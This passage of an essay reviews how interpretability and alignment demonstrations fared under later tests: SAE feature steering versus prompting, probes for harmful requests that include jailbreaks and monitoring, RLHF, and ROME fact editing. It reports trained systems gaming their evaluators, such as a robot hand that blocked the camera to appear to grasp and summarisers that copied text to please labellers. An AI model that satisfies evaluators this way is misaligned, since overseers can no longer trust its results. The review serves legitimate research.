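If 4 out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is 5/101, or just under 0.05. In one demonstration, the researchers trained linear probes on BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights. In another, the probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers beat probes on the random networks.

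The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the words themselves, and it remains after they pass through random layers. The probe correctly detects the information, but its success is not evidence that BERT's training put it there.

A result that fails a control therefore no longer counts as evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an autoencoder has found concepts a model learned in training. If a good-looking gallery would appear 90% of the time when this is true and 85% of the time when it is false, seeing one should raise the estimate slightly, to about 51%, rather than lower it. Other evidence, such as a successful prediction about steering, is unaffected.

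The right control also depends on the claim. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a language model designed to have few active neurons at a time, and reports an automated interpretability score of 0.866 for its neurons. An ordinary dense model that predicts equally well scored 0.605, and a dense model of the same width scored 0.667. These comparisons are good evidence that sparsity raises the score. A comparison with an untrained sparse model would show how much of the score depends on what the model has learned.

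An explanation can pass a control and still be incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with two internal switches, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is on if either switch is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Both would easily beat a random network, yet each leaves out half of the mechanism. Forcing A on while the input is off would show that the B-only circuit is incomplete, because the real network's output would come on and the circuit's would not.

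The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. This exemption covers much of what Olah and Jermyn defend, but it applies less to a gallery used to argue that a method works.

### When researchers dispute the illusion

Accusing a method of producing illusions is also a claim that needs testing. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that a common way of checking interpretations could mislead researchers. The check takes the activations for two inputs, A and B, and copies the part that lies along one direction $v$ from B into A:

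$$u' = u_A + \big((u_B - u_A) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

If the output changes from A's answer to B's, researchers may conclude that the model stores the relevant information along $v$.

Their toy network shows the problem. It turns an input $x$ into three internal numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third. Suppose we run the network on input 1, but replace its component along the direction $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which combines the first two numbers equally, with the component from input 5. The internal numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The intervention produces the output for input 5 without changing the third number, because it uses the difference in the first number to make the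 second nonzero.

To detect such cases, Makelov and his co-authors split a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't. If the intervention works much less well with only the part that does, they call the original result an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply this test to the third number, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. The part of its direction that affects the next layer is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along only that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This keeps only 20% of the effect, compared with 40% for the suspect direction, so the test wrongly classifies the real pathway as an illusion.

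This objection depends on whether each part is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this, and they say it would make the apparent illusion larger. In the toy network, rescaling removes the illusion, because copying along the rescaled direction gives an output of exactly 5. But the suspect direction then passes the test too, since the next layer depends on only one direction and both tests end up using it. With or without rescaling, the test fails to pick out the bad direction in this example.

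Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from a real model, GPT-2. The directions in question changed its answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, on a task it gets right 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything, but Makelov and his co-authors relied on a different measure: how far the model's preference moves between two names, even if its answer stays the same.

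They argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in ways the next layer ignores, so a faithful description of them will often include such variation. They reject the word "illusion" for this but credit the original paper with advancing the field. The toy network still shows that an intervention can succeed without identifying the pathway a model normally uses, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* continues to cite the problem as an illusion. The reply shows that a test for illusions can give false alarms, so researchers should try such a test on cases where they already know the answer.

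## Steering and detection compared with simple alternatives

After the bridge demonstration, people could reasonably expect that turning up a feature would produce the behaviour its label describes without affecting the rest of the model. They could also expect features to steer better than older methods and to make good detectors, since a feature that is active on scam emails should help find them. From October 2024, researchers tested these expectations with measured rates and comparisons.

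### Anthropic's follow-up with 29 features

Five months after the demo, *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) reported a quantitative test on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers ran every test on each of 29 features related to social bias and politics, so the results include the features that did nothing useful. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and with questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes. They measured political views with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

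Steering strengths ranged from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The post cites the May paper for details of its method, so these strengths are presumably multiples of each feature's maximum, as they were there. If so, the published examples of the bridge and the scam email, both at ten times the maximum, used a strength at which the model was noticeably worse at ordinary questions.

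Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of this decline in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with the feature for gender bias awareness. Without steering, it gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and wrote that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about how few men teach in elementary schools.

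Within the workable range, features often had the effects their labels suggested. Raising the strength of a "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. These results, measured over whole sets of questions, were consistent with the impression the demonstrations had given.

The results gave much less support to the expectation that steering would leave everything else unchanged. Turning up the gender-bias feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active on text about age. Turning up the pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers increased them by only 3.9%. Someone choosing between these two features by label to change the model's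 answers on immigration would have picked the weaker one.

The label "gender bias awareness" could also mislead people into thinking that turning up the feature makes a model fairer, when it made the bias score worse. Anthropic points out that its labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, and that those texts don't necessarily match the feature's effect on the output.

The most encouraging results came from two features for neutrality and balance, which tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmark. These two features were the best performers among 29, so their effects might well be smaller on new questions.

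The researchers also made a small comparison with prompting. They wrote five instructions on each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and placed them before the questions. With the abortion instructions, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from about 13% to 83%. Prompting had side effects too, since the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from about 16% to 51% under the same instructions. The effects of prompting could also be hard to predict. Telling the model that it "generally" opposed abortion produced 83% anti-abortion answers, while telling it that it was "strongly" against abortion produced 68%.

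Anthropic concluded that the two methods had comparable profiles, but stressed that the experiment was limited. The side effects of steering may therefore come as much from the model as from the method. Opinions on abortion and immigration go together in the text a model learns from, so any method that shifts one may shift the other. But the comparison gave no reason to think that steering was more precise than an instruction, although describing the bridge demo as "surgical" might have led people to expect that.

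### How AxBench scores a steered answer

The 29 features covered a narrow subject, and the comparison with prompting was an afterthought. *AxBench*, which a Stanford-led team released in January 2025, made that comparison its main purpose. The team tested two layers in each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the features of Google's public SAEs.

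For every concept, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model acted as judge and gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The researchers combined the three with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{r} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

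Here $c$ is the concept score, $r$ the score for responding to the instruction and $f$ the fluency score. If any of them is zero, the total is zero.

An example from a later study shows how much this rule matters. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) amplified a "China" feature in the 9-billion-parameter model and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It replied with a guide to Beijing, recommending the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The ordinary average of these scores is 1, halfway up the scale, but the harmonic mean is 0.

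With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then added advice to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 1.5.

The rule makes sense for someone who wants a working assistant. It is less suitable for judging whether a direction represents China, because the Beijing guide is fairly good evidence that it does. A feature can score zero on every prompt in this benchmark and still support Templeton and colleagues' existence claim.

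The benchmark also tuned the strength of each method separately for each concept. The researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. The best strength varies a lot between concepts, so testing at one fixed strength would have underrated every method that depends on it.

### What AxBench found

The table gives average scores for some of the methods. Steering scores run from 0 to 2. Detection scores are the chance that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

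| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts only | not applicable | 0.914 |

LoRA retrains a model with little compute by adding a small number of new weights. Difference-in-means is the older kind of steering vector, which comes from averaging activations on example texts. ReFT-r1, which the team invented, trains a single direction to do both steering and detection.

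Prompting easily won the steering test, even against the team's own method. Its margin over SAEs is larger than it may look. An answer scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0, and between 1 and 2 otherwise. The SAE average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of SAE-steered answers scored above 0, compared with at least 44% of prompted answers.

Difference-in-means also beat SAE features. In a small comparison by Templeton and colleagues, features had usually steered better, but against vectors built from only one or two examples per side. *AxBench* used 72 per side, at less than a cent per concept, and difference-in-means came out ahead on about 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half a win. That advantage is modest, and the SAE feature still did better on many concepts.

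Linear probe directions were among the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering towards them. For SAE features, using labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A feature gallery is therefore a poor guide to which features will steer well.

That rise in detection also suggests that many of the original labels were bad. A language model had written them from top examples, and the team notes that they tended to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. Some of the low SAE scores must therefore be due to the labels rather than the features. This is a fair defence of the features, but anyone who relied on the public labels would have had the same trouble.

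A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, scored 0.914 on the detection test. The team had generated the test passages with a language model, which seems to have left clues in the wording. A score above 0.9 therefore doesn't show that a method has found anything subtle in the activations. The word-count result also makes the 0.695 look worse, because a much simpler method scored higher on the same test.

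### The Eiffel Tower chatbot

The researcher who rebuilt Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower wanted to know why the benchmark scores were so low when the original demo had succeeded. He kept the benchmark's three scores and their harmonic mean, used a different judge, and focused on one concept in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He chose a middle-layer feature whose most strongly activating texts were clearly about the tower.

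The main difficulty was choosing the steering strength. When he asked the model who it was, a strength of 8 produced a claim to be a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive nonsense. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. No single setting was right for both questions. This matters a great deal to someone who has to choose one setting for everybody, though a person who adjusts the strength for each screenshot would never notice it.

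He then tested a range of steering strengths on 50 prompts. At low strengths the model behaved normally and did not mention the tower. It began mentioning the tower when the strength reached about half the usual size of the activations at that layer, and its fluency dropped abruptly at about the same point. At higher strengths it stopped mentioning the tower and repeated the letter E. The best setting was about twice the feature's highest recorded activation. Anthropic had clamped its bridge feature at ten times the maximum, and he could not explain how Claude had stayed coherent at that level.

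At the best setting, on 400 other prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is about 1.0, but the average overall score was 0.44 because many answers failed completely on at least one measure. At least 56% of answers must have scored zero overall. An unsteered copy with a written instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67.

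He improved on this. Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more often without making it less fluent, although clamping had done worse than addition in *AxBench*. Choosing words less randomly and penalizing repetition made the text more fluent. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at once helped very little. After these changes, the outputs for about 20% of prompts still scored zero on at least one measure, and the written instruction still worked clearly better.

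The demo and the benchmark results are largely compatible. With a well-chosen feature and careful tuning, steering can produce a recognisable obsession on most prompts, and Claude 3 Sonnet was a much larger model that may have been less degraded by steering. The benchmark tested steering on hundreds of concepts, with little tuning and some badly labelled features.

### Choosing better features

If poor feature choice caused much of the problem, choosing better features should raise the scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that respond to a pattern in the input from features that promote particular words in the output. For example, one early-layer feature is active on the word "primary". Steering with it had little useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as though the previous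 word had been "primary". Steering with a late-layer feature that promotes "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

To tell the two kinds apart, they steer the model strongly on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the feature's associated words become. This measure, which they call the output score, takes only one run of the model per feature. In random samples from every layer, few features scored well on both this measure and a similar one for detecting inputs.

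Arad and colleagues then applied the output score to the benchmark's concepts in the 9-billion-parameter model and dropped the features that scored low. The remaining features had an average steering score of 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing it with the figures published in *AxBench*. When they reran the benchmark without any filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. Prompting had scored above 1.07 at both layers.

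A filter can also raise an average without improving any feature. Suppose an SAE scores 1 on three concepts and 0 on seven, for an average of 0.3. If a filter removes six of the failures, the average rises to 0.75, but a person who wanted one of those six concepts has no feature to steer with. The filter is still useful because it tells people in advance which features are likely to work. But an average over the remaining concepts is not comparable with prompting's average over the full set.

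*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by measuring how the score changes as a filter keeps more or fewer of the concepts. On 500 concepts in the smaller Gemma model, a filter based on both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output raised the score by 23.2% over no filter, from only 0.140. It beat the output score by 30.5%, which implies that filtering by the output score alone did slightly worse than no filter in this test. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that another selection method improved results on three models, with the smallest relative gain on the largest model. Better selection seems to help in general, but how much it helps depends heavily on the method and the model.

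The share of features that respond to steering also varies by layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) screened features for relevance to a task and for some effect on the output, then tested steering on those that passed. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the tested features at layer 20 did not respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. A demonstration of one feature that responds does not show how many others fail to.

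Jørgensen and Hansen published the strongest reply to the benchmark in May 2026. They suspected that automatic labels had hurt SAEs' performance, so they used human-written labels instead. These came from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. They required each tag to appear at least 50 times, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They tuned this procedure on seven forums at one layer, and kept a second layer and the other four forums for testing.

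With these features, steering scores on several forums came close to the published reference score for LoRA. On the concept score alone, steering nearly matched prompting, so the features usually pushed the model towards the topics in their new labels. This restores some of the confidence the demonstrations had created, because it shows that a label can predict a feature's effect well when people match the two carefully.

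The comparison with LoRA is less solid. LoRA was scored on the original benchmark's concepts, many of them obscure, while the features were scored on popular topics for which the procedure had already found a good match. Prompting scored better on these topics than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have too. Prompting still beat steering on the full score. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that the procedure failed to produce good steering in Llama 3.1 8B.

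They also found some faults in the judge. When they amplified a "Spain" feature and asked for an example of code, the model wrote the code's comment and message in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 on whether it included the concept. Errors like this lower the scores for steering, though probably not by enough to explain the gap.

They also suggest that comparing steering with prompting is somewhat unfair, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions but not to be steered. This is a reasonable point if the scores are used to judge the scientific value of SAEs, but someone who needs a chatbot to talk about baseball has no reason to care why prompting works better. Jørgensen and Hansen seem to agree, since they describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

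### Detecting harmful requests

Detection is closer than steering to what safety researchers want from features. For example, a company might want to detect when a user asks for help with something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with this.

The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe. A linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few features should have to rely on the concepts that matter. This prediction follows from the idea that features are the model's own concepts, and it could easily have been right.

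The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmful-looking requests with a harmless purpose, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

On the new prompts, an ordinary linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

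SAEs lose information, which is part of the explanation. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score on the new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

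A near-perfect probe is useful in itself. It takes little compute to run, and Smith and colleagues think companies could already use such probes to monitor advanced models. But the test used known jailbreaks, and an attacker who knew about the probe might find prompts that it misses.

### 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked the same question on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent. Both men had also helped build the public SAEs that the two studies used, and had more reason to hope the SAEs would succeed than fail.

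The comparison imitates the choice a working researcher would face. A researcher with five standard methods tries each one, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and measures it on a separate test set. A second researcher does the same with SAE probes added to the five methods. If SAEs are useful, the second researcher should get better test scores. The researchers who ran the comparison call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

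Neither person may look at the test scores before choosing, because choosing by test score inflates the result. Suppose two methods both have a true score of 0.80, and chance moves each test result up or down by 0.02. A researcher who always reports the higher result will get 0.82 three times out of four and 0.78 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.81. The second method then seems to help, although it is no better than the first. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels admit that they initially chose the best method by its test score, and that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until they stopped doing so.

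With plenty of data, SAE probes were the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them to the collection slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had half expected this, so they also tested harder conditions where they thought features would help. They cut the training data to as little as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions.

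They also tested probes on data that differed from the training data and got much the same results as DeepMind. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature, whose label mentioned living rooms, scored 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had responded to the bridge in every language that Templeton and colleagues tried, so people who saw that result might have assumed that features generally work across languages.

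Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to explain why a team at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That team had used a single dataset. Its SAE probe also used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, while most probes use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable advantage by training them to find the most useful tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%, so the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come largely from a weak baseline.

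Newer SAE designs did not clearly help either. Among eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the later ones did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Designers steadily improved reconstruction over the same period, but this did not clearly improve performance on a task that people might care about.

Some readers of *Takeaways* thought the test was unfair. One commenter argued that even an ideal SAE might lose, because a model may have no feature for a question like whether one statement follows from another, while an ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. One reply was that the results admittedly matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovery, but that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's concepts but miss the ones people need. Another objection was that the test used the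 same layer for every task, when the relevant feature might be in a different one. A later reply was that this objection is fair in principle, but that trying several layers probably wouldn't make much difference.

### Finding flaws that nobody had looked for

SAEs did better when researchers used them to find problems in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They corrected this before the main experiment and doubt that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. The correction must also have helped the linear probes that went on to beat the SAEs.

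Kantamneni and colleagues had two similar successes. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a punctuation feature led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often conflicted with the official labels, and many of the sentences where they conflicted looked ungrammatical. A panel of three language models judged about 25% of 1,000 sampled labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

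Ordinary probes could also expose these problems, although the researchers at first thought that only an SAE could. Nanda suggested running a probe over a large collection of text and looking at the words that activated it most. The probe trained on the ChatGPT data was most active on punctuation, which revealed the same flaw. An ordinary probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. The SAE still made the work considerably easier because its features already had labels and example texts online. It also splits a probe's evidence into separate parts, so it might reveal a second or third flaw that the strongest one would hide in an ordinary probe.

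These cases fit the use that Templeton and colleagues had expected to be most valuable, finding things nobody had thought to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, makes this the central argument for SAEs. The negative findings concern tasks in which a person supplies the concept, so the paper concludes that they should not discourage researchers from using SAEs to discover new concepts.

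The distinction is sound, but most of the evidence for discovery in these two studies is a few successes that the researchers happened to notice. Nobody counted how many prominent features led to no discovery, or measured how long it would have taken to find the same flaws by other means. *Takeaways* proposes a benchmark in which people must do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, and suggests that SAEs might outperform other methods on it.

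## Other alignment demonstrations followed to their later tests

The record of features and circuits may not be typical of alignment research. Researchers have also had years to test some vivid demonstrations of other methods. In three of these, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a language model came to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a chatbot seemed to forget Harry Potter.

### A backflip learned from comparisons

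Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and normally someone has to write the formula for that reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) showed a clip of a simulated one-legged robot that had learned to backflip without such a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

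The technical paper, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explains how the choices become a reward. A second network gives each moment of a clip a score. If the scores in two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the scores for two clips total 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the person's actual choices. The robot practises to raise its score, and the person then compares clips of the new behaviour.

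The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, and they picked a task that is easy to judge and hard to specify. As a baseline, OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and they considered the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one trained from feedback. But they compared only one clip from each method, and the judges had built one of the methods.

The same paper contained much better evidence. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known reward, which they withheld from the system and used only for scoring. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the feedback. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks, which is a demanding comparison because the ordinary system was trained on the true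 reward.

The Atari results were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the method beat ordinary training on the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. OpenAI's post also described a robot that placed its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

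OpenAI hoped that such techniques would be a step towards safe systems that learn human goals. The clip was weak evidence for that, since most goals are harder to judge by eye than a backflip. Even a double backflip needed a change to the method. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the double backflip with 300 comparisons, using a reward that drew on earlier moments to count rotations, while a reward that scored each moment separately failed.

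The clip was better suited to answering doubts about whether training AI on expensive human judgements was practical. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it wasn't. One success is strong evidence against the view that something can't be done at a reasonable cost.

OpenAI then tested the method on language, where the models, like the grasping robot, learned what pleased the evaluator. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used 60,000 human labels for summarisation, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers had asked the labellers only to check accuracy, but the labellers preferred copied sentences. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported the following year that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on feedback did better than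 one with 12 billion trained only on written examples. Labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models wrote up to the length limit.

OpenAI later used the method to make GPT-3 follow written instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became a standard part of training chatbots. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that preference data drives this stage of training and is difficult to replace. The method is useful, but its early faults show that a system can satisfy its evaluators without doing what its developers wanted.

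### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a language model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL a factual prompt, scrambled the model's representation of the subject, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 statements, the important states clustered in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers concluded that the MLP modules there work like a memory, in which an input (the key) representing the subject retrieves an output (the value) representing stored facts about it.

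To test this, they rewrote single facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one weight matrix $W$ so that the subject's key $k_*$ retrieves a new value $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, helps limit how much an edit disturbs other memories. Suppose for simplicity that $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length one. A subject whose key is at right angles to $k_*$ is then unaffected. For a subject whose key has a similarity of 0.6 to $k_*$, the output moves by 60% of the full change. An edit can therefore also change the outputs for subjects with similar keys.

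In an example on the project's website, Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then gave answers consistent with that location when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin and what sights were nearby. The website presents this as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it, and lists fixing models' mistakes as one aim of the research. A reader could reasonably expect that editing a fact would also change the model's answers about whatever follows from that fact.

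To test ROME beyond the example, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, and compared ROME with other methods. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

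| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were more likely to find ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent. The researchers wrote that ROME edits one fact at a time and was meant as a tool for understanding, not as a practical way to train models. They added that an edit works in only one direction, so changing what the Space Needle is known for does not change what Seattle is known for.

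### What happened to edited facts

The Berlin example required the model to draw a consequence from the edited fact, which a paraphrase of that fact doesn't test. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences on thousands of edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For instance, if a model learns that Prince has a new sibling, it should also change its answer about the professions of Prince's siblings. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand, so the failures came from the edit and not from missing knowledge.

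Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editing methods. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored about 38% on questions that combined the edited fact with facts about the new answer, which is roughly what the Berlin prompt required. GPT-J was much less accurate on the logical consequences of edits to popular subjects (5.5%) than of edits to random ones (53.8%). The Eiffel Tower is presumably a popular subject, so the published example may have been unusually successful for an edit of its kind.

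Cohen and colleagues also tried a simple baseline that left the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. As with steering in *AxBench*, prompting did better than altering the model's internals. It isn't a complete substitute for editing, though, because someone has to store the new facts and supply the right one with each question.

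Keeping a model up to date also requires more than one edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary tasks. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit would cripple the model. Before that point, ROME still caused far less forgetting than fine-tuning did.

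A fault in the code caused part of the collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the crippling edits to the original implementation, and a corrected version made 5,000 edits to GPT-J without destroying its general abilities. The earlier test result was accurate for the software people were using, but it understated how well the underlying method could work.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used the corrected ROME and still found a large gap between earlier scores and realistic ones. They edited models to fix questions the models had answered wrongly, then asked them again. Six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, against about 96% under the usual scoring. The usual test gave the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have started with another name still got credit for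 continuing "Horacio" with "Coppola". The test also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any errors after that point.

Two newer methods lowered the average, so it understates ROME's performance. On Llama 2 7B, ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, slightly below a fine-tuning baseline at 61.1%. On Llama 3 8B, it beat fine-tuning, 69.1% to 56.0%. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row, average success across methods dropped to about 10%.

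A more basic doubt is whether edited models know the new fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent methods that build on ROME's approach. After an edit changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. The edits seem to have linked a name to a word with little regard for the rest of the sentence, rather than taught the models the fact.

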